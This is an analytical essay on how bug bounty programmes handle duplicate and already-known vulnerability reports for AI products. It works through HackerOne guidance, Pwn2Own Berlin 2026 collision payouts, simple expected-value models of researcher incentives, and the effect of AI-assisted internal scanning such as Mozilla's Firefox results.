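HackerOne advises vendors to pay for a duplicate report that leads to concrete changes, and gives an example. One researcher reports that a site's comment field lets an attacker's script run in other visitors' browsers, and proves it with a harmless pop-up box. A second researcher reports the same field but combines it with a weakness in how the site handles logins, and takes over another user's account. The vendor closes the second report as a duplicate but pays a bonus for it, though HackerOne doesn't suggest an amount.

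The second researcher could reasonably ask for more than a bonus. The login weakness sounds like a separate flaw, since repairing the comment field would leave it in place. If the vendor didn't know about it, it would count as a new finding under the same-fix test, with its own bounty. A bonus fits better when the second researcher has only shown that the first flaw is worse than it looked.

If an outside researcher is the first to report a $10,000 flaw that the company already knows about internally, Microsoft's old 10% rate would have paid her $1,000, and its present rule can pay her the full $10,000. HackerOne suggests paying half the bounty for some long-open flaws, which would give her $5,000, but only if she reported after the de-duplication window had ended. Microsoft's present rule has no waiting period and limits the cost to one extra payment per flaw.

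A grace period gives the vendor's staff a head start, and HackerOne recommends one for flaws that have just become public. Say somebody publishes a flaw on 1 June in a library that the invented coding assistant uses. For 30 days, the vendor can look for the library in its own products and patch them without owing a bounty to everyone who reports the flaw after reading the announcement. If the assistant is still vulnerable in July, the vendor should pay for a report. Researchers know when the grace period ends, so several may well report the flaw on the same morning.

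Anthropic has two overlapping time limits for public flaws. It decides case by case whether to pay for a flaw whose official patch has been out for less than seven days, but its list of exclusions covers widely publicised flaws whose patch is less than 30 days old. A flaw patched five days ago could fall under both. The rules can both stand because Anthropic keeps discretion over the exclusions, but a researcher can't tell from them whether to expect payment.

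A vendor could also apply a grace period to newly released code. For the first few days, a researcher who reported a flaw would get nothing if the vendor's own scanners also found it within that period. Vendors would avoid paying for flaws that a nightly test was about to catch, but a researcher could report a flaw two days before the scanners found it and still get nothing. Anthropic's nearest rule is milder. For a month after releasing a beta or research preview, it treats flaws in that product as "non-core", which presumably lowers the bounty, but it doesn't give its own staff priority.

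### Reputation points

On HackerOne, a duplicate's effect on reputation depends on how the vendor closes the original report. Ben gets two points for each duplicate of a resolved report, so he would need four duplicates to overtake the seven points Ana gets for one original. If the vendor closes Ana's report as not applicable, Ben loses five points, even if his report was clearer and demonstrated a real flaw that hers did not.

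This could have hurt the people who reported Lovable's exposed chats. If an analyst had marked the first report "not applicable", everyone whose report of the same real flaw was marked as a duplicate of it would have lost five points.

The vendor's label also matters for internally known flaws, because a report of a known issue earns no points if it is closed as informative but can earn two if it is closed as a duplicate. It is less clear what score an internal duplicate should get, since there is no earlier HackerOne report. A bonus doesn't change the label, so the researcher who showed the account takeover would be paid something but would still have a duplicate on her record.

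### How Pwn2Own pays for collisions

The security company Trend Micro runs the hacking contest Pwn2Own through its Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the affected vendors. Contestants attack products on stage for cash prizes. If a contestant's bug was already known, ZDI calls it a collision and usually pays a smaller prize.

The Zero Day Initiative's rules for its Berlin contest of May 2026 required bugs that neither it nor the vendor knew about. If a bug was already known, "as evidenced by the vendor or Sponsor", ZDI could still accept the entry and pay less, but the rules set no percentage. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the rule mentions evidence, and the vendor has to convince an outside organisation. But ZDI does not promise to show the contestant that evidence.

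ZDI also draws the order of attempts at random. Childs (2026) explains in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that the prize money falls in later rounds, but the points for a new bug do not. The points decide who wins the overall title, Master of Pwn.

The table below sorts the AI-related entries by product, using the daily results in Childs (2026), *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and the first prizes listed in the Childs schedule. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are coding assistants. Ollama and LM Studio run models on a user's own computer, and LiteLLM passes requests on to models. NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge converts models between formats, and its Container Toolkit gives isolated programs access to graphics chips. Oracle's product and Chroma are databases.

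| Product | First prize | Paid for new bugs, in order | Paid for collisions | Failed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $40,000 | None | $20,000, $20,000, $20,000 | None |
| Claude Desktop | $40,000, listed as Claude Code | None | $10,000 | None |
| OpenAI Codex | $40,000 | $40,000, $20,000, $20,000 | $10,000 | 1 failed |
| Cursor | $30,000 | $30,000, $15,000 | None | None |
| LiteLLM | $40,000 | $40,000 | $8,000, $17,750 | None |
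| LM Studio | $40,000 | $40,000, $20,000 | None | 1 withdrawn |
| Ollama | $40,000 | None | $28,000 | None |
| Megatron Bridge | $20,000 | $20,000, $10,000, $10,000 | $2,500 | None |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | $50,000 | $50,000, $25,000 | None | 1 failed |
| Chroma | $20,000 | $20,000 | None | None |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | $40,000 | None | None | 1 failed |

Of the 27 entries, 23 worked on stage, and nine of those were collisions. ZDI paid $136,250 for the nine, a little over a quarter of what it paid for all the AI-related entries. The four entries against Claude Code and Claude Desktop all worked, but all were collisions, and together they earned $70,000.

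### What share of the prize a collision earned

The dollar amounts are misleading because they mix two reductions, one for a known bug and one for a late place in the draw. The Windows 11 entries show the effect of the draw alone, because all five winning contestants used new bugs. The first earned $30,000, the second and third $15,000 each, and the fourth and fifth $7,500 each, but all five received three points.

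ZDI paid each of these three collisions half of what a new bug would have earned at that point. The Codex collision came after another team had won the $40,000 prize with a new bug. A second new bug would have earned $20,000, so the collision earned $10,000. The Claude Code collision was the first successful entry against that target, when a new bug would have earned $40,000, so it earned $20,000. The Megatron Bridge collision came after three wins, when a new bug would have earned $5,000, and the team received $2,500.

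Since points do not fall with the round, they give a simpler measure of the deduction.

| Product and day | How ZDI described the overlap | Paid | Share of first prize | Share of full points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, day 1 | Known to the vendor | $10,000 | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Code, day 1 | Known to the vendor | $20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Code, day 3 | One bug shared with an earlier attempt | $20,000 | 50% | 50% |
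| LiteLLM, day 2 | One bug shared with an earlier attempt | $17,750 | 44% | 94% |
| Ollama, day 2 | One bug shared with an earlier attempt | $28,000 | 70% | 75% |
| Claude Code, day 3 | "Previously disclosed" | $20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Desktop, day 2 | "Previously known" | $10,000 | 25% | 50% |
| LiteLLM, day 1 | "Previously known" | $8,000 | 20% | 44% |
| Megatron Bridge, day 2 | "Previously known" | $2,500 | 13% | 50% |

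Second finders usually received half. The second LiteLLM entry lost only a sixteenth of its points, probably because most of the bugs in its attack were new. ZDI seems to have kept the first prize for Claude Code at $40,000 until somebody brought a new bug, which would explain why both third-day entries in Childs still earned $20,000. The Claude Desktop entry came second and earned half the points but only a quarter of the money, and Childs gives no reason. Claude Desktop was not on the list of targets in the rules, so ZDI may have set its prize separately.

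ZDI's descriptions leave some doubt about who already knew of a bug. A bug "known to the vendor" may have been found by the vendor's own staff or reported earlier by another researcher. "Previously known" could mean known to almost anyone. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that two of the four Claude Code entries collided with bugs found earlier in the same contest, but the daily results identify only one. The other may be the bug ZDI called "previously disclosed" or the one it called "previously known".

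The daily post is probably wrong about the Ollama result. Childs attributes the collision to a previous attempt, but the schedule has no other Ollama entry. Trend Micro describes the overlapping bug as known but unpatched, which fits the schedule better.

A contestant whose bug was already used in an earlier attempt might have received the larger prize if ZDI had drawn the names in a different order. The order makes no difference when the vendor already knew about the bug. This was the case for the Claude Code entry on the first day, which still earned $20,000. Under Anthropic's standing bounty, the same researcher would probably have received nothing if Anthropic had found the bug itself or had already received a report of it.

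### Known, unpatched bugs in 2025

ZDI had paid for AI bugs that the vendor already knew about the year before. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) lists three entries against NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs AI models for other programs. One failed. The other two each used a bug that NVIDIA knew about but had not patched, and each earned $15,000 and 1.5 points. Childs doesn't say whether both used the same bug. If they did, the second team received as much as the first for a bug that both NVIDIA and ZDI already knew about.

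Paying for a collision is easiest to justify when the bug is unpatched. The attack still worked, so NVIDIA's customers were still exposed, and two separate teams had shown that outsiders could find the flaw. Microsoft gives a similar reason for paying the first outsider who reports a flaw it already knows about, though ZDI paid two.

ZDI continued to pay for partial collisions at Pwn2Own in Ireland in October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*, reports that an attack on a Google Pixel 10 earned $150,000, half the first prize, even though it partly overlapped with a known problem. A team that broke a Samsung Galaxy S26 with one new bug and one known bug earned $8,250, against a first prize of $50,000. Antipov attributes the reduction to the known bug, but the prize may also have fallen because other contestants had already broken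 the phone six times. If ZDI used the same scale as in Berlin, an attack using only new bugs would have earned $12,500 by then, and the known bug reduced the team's payment by about a third.

### Why a standing programme may not be able to copy this

The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the Pwn2Own hacking contest, can limit the number of people it might have to pay. Its rules for Pwn2Own Ireland closed registration at 80 entries and allowed each contestant at most five, while Google was receiving around 200 reports a week in 2025. Pwn2Own contestants also have to travel to the venue, make the attack work within three ten-minute attempts, and hand over the working exploit with a technical paper, so few people would enter with a flaw a chatbot had made up.

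The fixed date makes copying harder because contestants have to register and file a form for each target before the event. Nobody can see a bug demonstrated on the first day and enter the contest with it on the second. ZDI also limits each company to one registration.

A standing programme has neither protection. If a vendor promised half the bounty to everyone who reported a known flaw before it was fixed, Ana could report a $10,000 flaw and then describe it to nine friends, who would each submit their own report and collect $5,000. The vendor would owe $55,000 for one flaw and could not easily tell the friends from nine people who had found it independently. A vendor could keep the cost predictable by paying only one later reporter, as Microsoft in effect does for internally known flaws. Whether partial payment would also lead people to look harder for flaws is a separate question.

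The third difference is who pays. A vendor that closes a report as an internal duplicate saves itself a bounty. At Pwn2Own, Trend Micro pays the prize for a Claude Code bug, so Anthropic saves no money by telling ZDI that it already knew about the bug, though it might still prefer that the public think it did. ZDI does save money when it accepts such a claim, and its decisions are final, so a contestant still has to trust the organisation that pays her. But ZDI depends on researchers coming back with new bugs, and it deals with many vendors, so it has less reason to favour any one vendor than that vendor has to favour itself.

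Trend Micro also gets more from a collision than a vendor would. The contest rules give it ownership of the exploit and the technical paper, and a successful attack on stage brings publicity even if the bug is already known. A vendor that already has a good record of the flaw may learn little from a second report.

The limits that make collision payments affordable also keep some researchers out. Trend Micro says it received a record number of submissions for Berlin and "had to be selective about whom to admit". For Ireland, ZDI required contestants to have already earned at least $15,000 from it, though it allowed up to ten exceptions. A newcomer with a working attack on Claude Code might therefore never get to compete. Anthropic's bounty would accept her report but pay her nothing if somebody else had reported the same flaw the day before.

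## How the rules shape what researchers and vendors do

A researcher spends days looking for a flaw before she learns whether somebody else has already found it. Whether she should start depends on how likely she is to come second and what the vendor pays second finders. The vendor also weighs what it stands to gain or lose when it decides how hard to look for flaws itself, how fast to fix them and how to close other people's reports.

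### What a search is worth

A rough model needs only five numbers. B is the bounty, and p is the chance that a search turns up a valid flaw. If it does, k is the chance that somebody else was first, and s is the share of the bounty that the vendor pays for a duplicate. The search costs the researcher c, mostly in working time. Her expected gain is

pB[(1 − k) + sk] − c

The term in square brackets is the average share of the bounty that she receives for a valid flaw. She receives the full bounty with probability 1 − k and a share s of it with probability k.

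Suppose B is $10,000, p is 0.3 and c is $1,500. If nobody else were looking, she would earn $3,000 on average from the search, or $1,500 after subtracting c. The table shows her average gain as competition grows.

| Chance that somebody was first | Duplicates earn nothing | Duplicates earn 10% | Duplicates earn 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 25% | $750 | $825 | $1,125 |
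| 50% | $0 | $150 | $750 |
| 75% | −$750 | −$525 | $375 |
| 100% | −$1,500 | −$1,200 | $0 |

If duplicates earn nothing, the researcher breaks even at k = 0.5. A 10% share, Microsoft's old rate for flaws it already knew about, raises that point only to about 0.56. A 50% share raises it to k = 1, so she doesn't lose money on average however crowded the target is. The drawback for the vendor is that it would be paying people to look for flaws it was certain to have on file.

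Both other researchers and the vendor's own staff contribute to k. If each group has an independent 30% chance of having found the bug first, the chance that neither has is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so k is 0.51 and the search no longer pays. The researcher can guess the other researchers' chance from the age of the programme and her own past results, but she has almost no basis for guessing the staff's chance unless the vendor publishes figures.

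Her income also varies widely around these averages. At k = 0.4, with nothing paid for duplicates, she gains $300 per search on average, but 82 searches in 100 earn her nothing. Some people can't cope with such irregular income, even if they would come out ahead over a few years.

The model counts only money from the vendor. It leaves out reputation points, job offers, other buyers for the flaw, and learning. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 researchers to list what they liked and disliked about bug bounties, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Learning ranked second among the benefits, behind money and well ahead of reputation. Somebody who is learning may search even at an expected loss, and a duplicate at least confirms that she found something real.

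### Reporting early and thinly

Suppose a researcher has a working attack and needs four more days to find out how far the flaw extends. If there is a 5% chance each day that somebody else reports it, waiting gives her about a 19% chance of losing the bounty. If she could earn $10,000 by reporting now, a fuller report would have to earn roughly $12,300 to be worth the delay. Few vendors promise that much extra for thoroughness, so she reports the attack without investigating further.

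Researchers can have a reason to send unchecked reports even when they aren't racing to report first. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models researchers who divide their time between finding possible flaws and checking that the flaws are real. In the model, the vendor pays for valid reports and does not penalize invalid ones. Checking therefore earns researchers nothing, and their best strategy is to report everything unchecked.

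Laszka and his co-authors compared three remedies for invalid reports. The vendor could accept reports only from people with a good enough record, limit how many reports each person sends, or deduct money for invalid reports. In their numerical example, only one discovery in five was real, and some researchers were much better at checking than others. The record requirement raised the vendor's net benefit by up to 31%, the limit by 13% and the deduction by 52%. Those percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration, so the ranking is probably more useful, as is the warning that too tight a limit can leave the vendor worse off.

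They define invalid reports as spam, false alarms and out-of-scope findings, which leaves out duplicates. Their remedies wouldn't work the same way for internal duplicates, because a researcher can find out by further testing whether a flaw is real, but not whether the vendor already has a ticket for it. If a vendor counted internal duplicates against her record, she could do little except report even faster or search less.

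*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a game-theoretic study in the journal Management Science, groups duplicate and invalid reports together. In its model, penalising people for such reports reduces their number but can leave the vendor worse off, presumably because the penalty also discourages the searching that leads to good reports. Technology that makes sorting reports cheaper helps the vendor, provided it isn't too expensive itself.

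### Choosing where to look

A researcher can lower k by testing features that fewer people examine. Suppose she can spend her $1,500 worth of time on either a login page that many people test or an obscure feature for importing old files. On the login page, she has a 40% chance of finding a valid flaw, and any valid flaw she finds has a 60% chance of being a duplicate. For the import feature, the chances are 20% and 10%.

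| Target | Average gain if duplicates earn nothing | Average gain if duplicates earn 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Login page | $100 | $1,300 |
| Import feature | $300 | $400 |

If a vendor pays only the first finder, a researcher is better off testing the import feature, where the vendor is more likely to learn something new. If the vendor also pays half for duplicates, she is much better off testing the login page, where many others are already looking. Critics of first-only rules tend to overlook that paying second finders, though kinder to them, may lead to more duplicate reports.

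Researchers seem to move away from crowded programmes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) studied public programmes on HackerOne. According to the summary in a paper by Laszka and his co-authors, it found that rewards rose more slowly than the difficulty of finding flaws, so researchers tended to switch to newly launched programmes. Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 people, of whom half preferred newer programmes and six preferred older ones, some because those had more experience of handling reports. Three of the 24 said that duplicates are mainly a problem for people who go after easy flaws.

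The first-only rule steers researchers away from crowded parts of a product, but it works less well when the vendor's own staff have already found the same flaws. A researcher can see that a login page is popular, but she can't see that the vendor's engineers spent last month on the import feature. If she chooses the import feature to avoid duplicates, her work is wasted. A vendor could prevent this by telling researchers which parts of the product its staff are currently testing, without revealing any flaws.

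### Holding flaws back, publishing and leaving

Once a researcher has found a flaw, the search is behind her, and she only has to weigh the time it takes to write the report against the chance of a bounty. If that time is worth $200 and the bounty is $10,000, reporting pays unless she is more than 98% sure that somebody else found the flaw first. So the fear of a duplicate rarely explains, by itself, why a researcher would withhold a flaw she has already found.

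A researcher may still delay reporting a flaw if she could combine it with another for a larger bounty. Suppose the flaw would earn $2,000 alone and $10,000 in combination with a second one. She thinks she has a 40% chance of finding the second flaw within a month, and a 30% chance that somebody else reports the first one in the meantime, leaving her with nothing. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × $2,000) = $3,640 on average, before counting the extra work, compared with $2,000 for reporting now. Users stay exposed while she waits. Paying for duplicates would give her time to write a better report, but it would also make it less risky for her to hold the flaw back.

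Two researchers interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected a dispute over whether it was in scope. Researchers might also be reluctant to report to a vendor known for closing reports as internal duplicates, but the study doesn't cover that.

Publishing becomes more attractive after a vendor closes a report. If the vendor closed it as a duplicate without paying, the researcher no longer risks losing a bounty on that flaw by publishing, though she could still lose her place in the programme or its promise of no legal action. Publishing may also bring her credit and push the vendor to act. Guan published his Claude Code findings after Anthropic had closed his report, and a researcher made the Lovable flaw public after weeks of closed reports. Both cases fit this pattern, although neither shows that money was the motive.

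Dissatisfied researchers can also spend their time elsewhere. The best evidence on how strongly researchers respond to money comes from Google. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of Google's July 2024 reward increase, which raised the maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. They compared the months before and after the change, using 957 separate vulnerabilities reported by 487 researchers during 2023 and 2024.

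| | All vulnerabilities | Reports of exceptional quality |
|---|---|---|
| Number per month before | 35.4 | 1.5 |
| Number per month after | 48.3 | 4.7 |
| Rise in number | 37% | 211% |
| Rise in average payment | 177% | 157% |
| Elasticity | 0.21 | 1.34 |

The elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of flaws divided by the percentage rise in pay. Researchers responded weakly overall, but the number of exceptional reports roughly tripled. That figure rests on few reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was very productive. Wang and colleagues are cautious about claiming cause and effect because their tests for a sudden jump in the total number of flaws in July 2024 were inconclusive, though the evidence was stronger for flaws in the most sensitive products.

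A rise in duplicates cuts expected pay just as a lower bounty does. If k goes from 0.2 to 0.6, a researcher's expected pay for a valid flaw halves, from 80% of the bounty to 40%. If the elasticities also hold for cuts in pay, the vendor would lose about 10% of all the flaws reported to it but around two thirds of the exceptional reports. This extrapolation is crude, because Google announced its new rewards, whereas researchers notice a rise in duplicates only gradually, and because people may respond differently to a cut than to a rise. Still, it suggests that the total number of reports is a poor guide to whether a programme is losing its best researchers.

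The study can't directly show how researchers react to duplicates, because Wang and colleagues counted each flaw once. It also doesn't establish whether Google's own staff and tools would have missed the flaws that outsiders found. Google could answer part of that question by counting the valid outside reports it closed because it already knew about the flaw.

### Suspicion and its cost

In Akgul and colleagues' survey, duplicates ranked fifth of 16 challenges, just behind poor support from platforms. Slow or missing replies ranked first and disappointing decisions second. Slow replies scored 0.130 and duplicates 0.078, which implies a 63% chance that a researcher would call slow replies the bigger problem of the two (0.130 / (0.130 + 0.078)). The chance that she would choose duplicates over fear of legal threats is 74%.

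The interviews explain some of the frustration. Six people linked duplicates to vendors that don't fix flaws soon enough. Four said it helps to be added to the original report, even without a reward, because it assures them that the vendor isn't lying. Five suspected that companies might trick researchers to avoid paying them, though they were speaking of disputes in general. Each person discussed only some of the topics, so the counts don't show how common these views are. The surveys are from around 2019 and 2020 and didn't ask separately about internal duplicates. A vendor can add a researcher to the original report for an external duplicate, but an internal ticket usually has no page on the platform for her to join.

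A researcher who suspects a vendor of cheating expects to earn less from a search, whether or not her suspicion is justified. In the first example, where duplicates pay nothing and there is a 30% chance that somebody else was really first, the search gains her $600 on average. If she believes that the vendor falsely closes more than 29% of new reports as internal duplicates, she expects to lose money and stops searching. An honest vendor that offers no evidence can lose her as easily as a dishonest one, so honest vendors have a selfish reason to show their records, or at least to let the platform see them.

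Zheng and colleagues used their trained language model to pick out HackerOne reports that looked invalid from the text. Vendors had accepted 59% of these reports when they came from high-reputation researchers, but only 31% when they came from low-reputation ones. The experienced researchers may have had better evidence in attachments that the model couldn't read. But if a newcomer's chance of getting a valid report out of a search is 0.2 instead of 0.3, she breaks even at k = 0.25 instead of 0.5, so she will give up on a programme while established researchers still find it worthwhile. The analysis excluded duplicates, so it can't show whether vendors also call a newcomer's report a duplicate more readily.

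### What a vendor gains from a false claim

A vendor that falsely says it already knew about a flaw keeps the bounty and still gets the report. The lie is unprofitable only if the chance of exposure, multiplied by what exposure would cost, is more than the bounty. If the bounty is $10,000 and the chance of exposure is 1%, exposure would have to cost more than $1 million. A large AI company might well lose that much in goodwill and missed reports, but a small one with few regular researchers might not.

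Outsiders can rarely prove that a company lied about having already found a bug, but employees can open the tracker and see that there is no ticket. The company would also need those employees to keep quiet after they leave. The engineer who closes the report doesn't keep the $10,000, so lying to avoid a single bounty carries a lot of risk for very little personal gain.

Vendors seem more likely to mislabel a new report as a duplicate through wishful thinking than through lying. For example, an engineer with a queue of reports and a nearly spent bounty budget might find an old ticket that says "review the settings loader" and sincerely decide that it covers the new report. The vendor then avoids paying the bounty, just as it would if the engineer had lied.

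Researchers' suspicion that vendors falsely claim to have already known about reported bugs is well documented in Akgul and colleagues' interviews. No such false claim has been proven so far in the AI cases of 2025 and 2026, and in the best-documented dispute, over the Claude Code sandbox, the public commit supports Anthropic. The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that vendors are honest, though, because a successful lie would leave no public trace.

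A vendor can be slow to repair known flaws without making any false claim, and under a first-only rule it pays no further bounties when researchers report them again, though the researchers lose time. Suppose a product has ten equally findable flaws, and five are on file but still open. Half of what researchers find will be duplicates, which is the break-even point in the first example. Repairing the five wouldn't create any new flaws to find, but researchers would stop spending days writing up the old ones.

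### The vendor's case against paying

Vendors run bounties to find flaws their own staff missed. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe outside researchers as filling the gaps left by internal teams' limited time, people and expertise. A report of a flaw that an engineer already understands and is repairing doesn't serve that purpose, and paying for it leaves less money for researchers who might find something new.

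But a duplicate report can be informative even if its text adds nothing new. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) criticises earlier studies for counting flaws and grading their severity while ignoring how likely other people were to find them. A severe flaw that nobody would have found for ten years is less urgent than a moderate one that three people found in a week. A second report is evidence that others are likely to find the flaw, which is roughly why Microsoft pays for the first outside report of a flaw it already knows about. A vendor can get this evidence without paying for duplicates, but only for as long as researchers keep sending reports.

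The vendor may also object that it has already paid for the discovery once, in salaries. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* is relevant because, unlike most models of bug bounties, it includes a vendor that searches for flaws itself. Each party's chance of finding a flaw first is its effort divided by the sum of everybody's effort and a constant for how hard the flaw is to find. For example, if the vendor's effort is 2, ten researchers put in 1 each, and the constant is 3, the vendor has a 2/15 (13%) chance of being first and the researchers together have a 10/15 (67%) chance. At $10,000 a flaw, the vendor expects to pay about $6,670. If it doubles its effort, the researchers' chance falls to 10/17 and the expected bounty to about $5,880.

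The vendor has therefore saved nearly $800 in bounties by searching harder. If it had to pay the first outsider to report each flaw that its staff had already found, it would lose that saving and part of its reason to search. In the model, vendors that are bad at finding flaws already search more than is good for society, because they want to avoid paying bounties, so weakening their incentive might do no harm. Skilled vendors search too little, and weakening their incentive would make that worse.

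Microsoft's rule avoids most of this problem, because it stops paying once a fix is out. Microsoft still saves a bounty if it finds a flaw internally and fixes it before an outsider reports it, but it saves nothing by only filing a ticket. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* assumes that the vendor fixes every flaw as soon as it finds it and that nobody lies about who was first. Its model therefore can't settle the two most common disputes between researchers and vendors, which are over known flaws that stay open and over claims that researchers can't check.

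An objection that is harder to answer is that paying outsiders for flaws the vendor already knows about rewards leaks. An employee with access to open tickets could describe any one of them to a friend, who reports the flaw and shares a bounty of up to $10,000. If the vendor consistently refuses to pay for flaws it already knows about, the tip earns them nothing.

Insiders can exploit their access to bug reports to collect bounties. In 2022, HackerOne dismissed an employee who had read outside researchers' reports on its platform and submitted the flaws to vendors under another name for bounties. A vendor's own employee could similarly pass internal tickets to an accomplice to claim a bounty, though no documented case of this has turned up. Vendors can make this harder by recording who opens each ticket and by looking closely at a report that arrives just after someone with no reason to read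 the matching ticket has opened it.

By contrast, a rule like Microsoft's is certain to cause double spending, since the company pays both its staff and the outsider for the same flaw.

### What a platform gains and loses by enforcing rules

A platform needs both vendors and researchers, but only the vendors pay it. If it insists that a vendor either prove it had already found a bug internally or pay the bounty, it pleases one researcher but risks losing the vendor's contract. The vendor can move to a competitor or receive reports directly, as Google and Microsoft do. Checking the evidence also takes staff time, and the platform would have to protect the records it saw.

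Of the people whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, eight had a negative view of platform mediation and five had a positive one. Four said it favours the companies that pay the platform, and two had asked for mediation and never got a response. Platforms generally can't overrule the vendor's final decision, but one person said that platform staff had helped them trust decisions they disagreed with, such as duplicates. A platform could offer roughly the same help with internal duplicates if it had seen the vendor's internal ticket.

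A platform benefits from enforcement if it keeps researchers from leaving. Enforcement works better as a rule for all the platform's customers than through case-by-case disputes, because then every vendor has to show evidence that it already knew about a bug, and none is put at a disadvantage by doing so. Honest vendors would also gain credibility that they can't easily establish alone, since a researcher has more reason to believe a third party than the company that saves money by not paying the bounty.

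A platform may be slow to notice that researchers are leaving, though. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models what happens when platforms make reports harder to submit, for example by demanding a deposit or a working attack, to keep out AI-written spam. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find severe flaws. Researchers join until the expected reward only just covers the trouble of taking part, so fewer take part when reports are harder to submit. The new rules don't affect attackers, because they never use the platform.

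In the main example, the stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from 25.8 to 8.8, so the vendor suffers more attacks but has fewer reports to process. Whether the vendor gains overall depends on how much work the reports cause. Oyama and colleagues measure this burden per unit of searching, in the model's own units, and the break-even point is about 0.211, above which the vendor gains from the stricter rules. With no processing burden, the vendor's costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3. A vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains in this example, because it could have reduced the number of researchers by paying less.

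With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a severe flaw rises from 0.0169 to 0.0230. A platform that tracks average earnings and success rates would see both improve while the product became less safe.

Oyama and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and the conclusion for a particular vendor changes if attackers gain less from a flaw than the example assumes. They did find a break-even point in all 14 sets of numbers they tried. Their model also omits spam, which the rules exist to keep out.

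The model has no internal finder either, but part of its analysis applies to internal duplicates. According to the paper, a wrongful rejection acts like an extra cost of taking part. Falsely or carelessly closing a report as an internal duplicate is a wrongful rejection, which discourages researchers and has no effect on attackers. A correct closure also discourages researchers, but the vendor's own staff have already found the flaw, and if they fix it promptly, users lose nothing. To compare the effects of false and correct closures, the model would need to include a vendor that searches for flaws and a delay between finding a flaw and fixing it.

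A platform could spot a careless vendor without reading every ticket, because it knows how many reports its analysts passed on as valid and how many of those each vendor then closed as internal duplicates. If most vendors close one in ten this way and one closes four in ten, the platform could ask that vendor for a sample of its internal tickets. The vendor may have a very good security team, but such a team should be able to produce the tickets easily.

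## How AI-assisted bug finding changes who is first

A vendor that closes an unusually high share of valid reports as internal duplicates may be doing so honestly, because it ran a good AI model over its code before the researchers did. Models that can read code and check whether a suspected bug is real have made such searches much easier, and outsiders run similar models on the same products. Both changes make it more likely that someone else has already found the bug a researcher reports.

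The vendor's search and the researcher's are also more alike than they used to be. If a product has 100 flaws and each side finds 30, two unrelated searches will have about nine flaws in common, so 30% of the researcher's finds will be duplicates. If both sides use the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to find the same flaws. If they have 24 in common, 80% of her finds will be duplicates, even though neither side has found more flaws than before. The break-even model still applies, but a researcher who uses the same tools as the vendor should assume a much higher chance that the vendor has already found the flaw she reports.

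The overlap matters less if the vendor promptly fixes the flaws it finds. A better model may also expose flaws that nobody could detect before, which may leave more for everyone to find, at least for a while.

### What vendors find in their own code

The best published figures come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and runs a bug bounty for it. In an announcement quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla reported that a scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down all the security bugs it fixed in April.

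| Source of the bug | Fixed in April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Other internal finds | 111 | 26% |
| Outside reports | 41 | 10% |
| Total | 423 | 100% |

Of the other 111 bugs found internally, about a third were found with Mythos but fixed in other releases, about a third were found with other models, and the rest were found by older methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd input until it crashes.

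Nine in ten of these bugs were internal finds, but outsiders were still finding bugs too. Mozilla fixed 41 that they reported, more than the 20 to 30 it fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025, and it also noticed a significant rise in outside reports. The table counts only fixed bugs, so it leaves out valid reports that Mozilla closed because its own staff had already found the bug. Mozilla doesn't give the number of those reports, which is the figure a researcher would most like to know.

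Mozilla's internal records are probably better than most scanner alerts. Its system asks a model to build a test case that triggers a bug in one part of the code, and Mozilla checks the result against known issues before engineers work on it. In the invented history of the settings loader, such a record would be closer to the ticket of 30 March, when a colleague had reproduced the attack, than to the unread alert of 2 March. Mozilla also plans to scan each code change as programmers make it, which could record a flaw before any user or outside researcher has the new version.

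Mozilla also had a head start because Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos to prevent abuse, as SecurityWeek explains. Most researchers had to use weaker models. Companies that build models always have this advantage for their own products, since they can run a new model on their own code before selling the model.

Engineers in OpenAI's internal effort, the Defense Factory, also use the company's models to reproduce flaws and test fixes, according to Pogorelec. No count was found of the flaws that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have detected in their makers' own products. Firefox is only a rough guide, because its code is large and old (one of the bugs was 20 years old) and an AI coding assistant is much newer.

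Vendors have changed their bounties in different directions. OpenAI raised its bounties in November and plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features, which its own scans have presumably had the least time to cover. Google restructured its Chrome rewards, and SecurityWeek reports that payments for individual bugs may fall, though Google expects to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. A complete attack on Chrome still earns up to $250,000. Both policies make sense if simple flaws have become easy to find and vendors want researchers to work on something else.

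### How often people found the same flaw before

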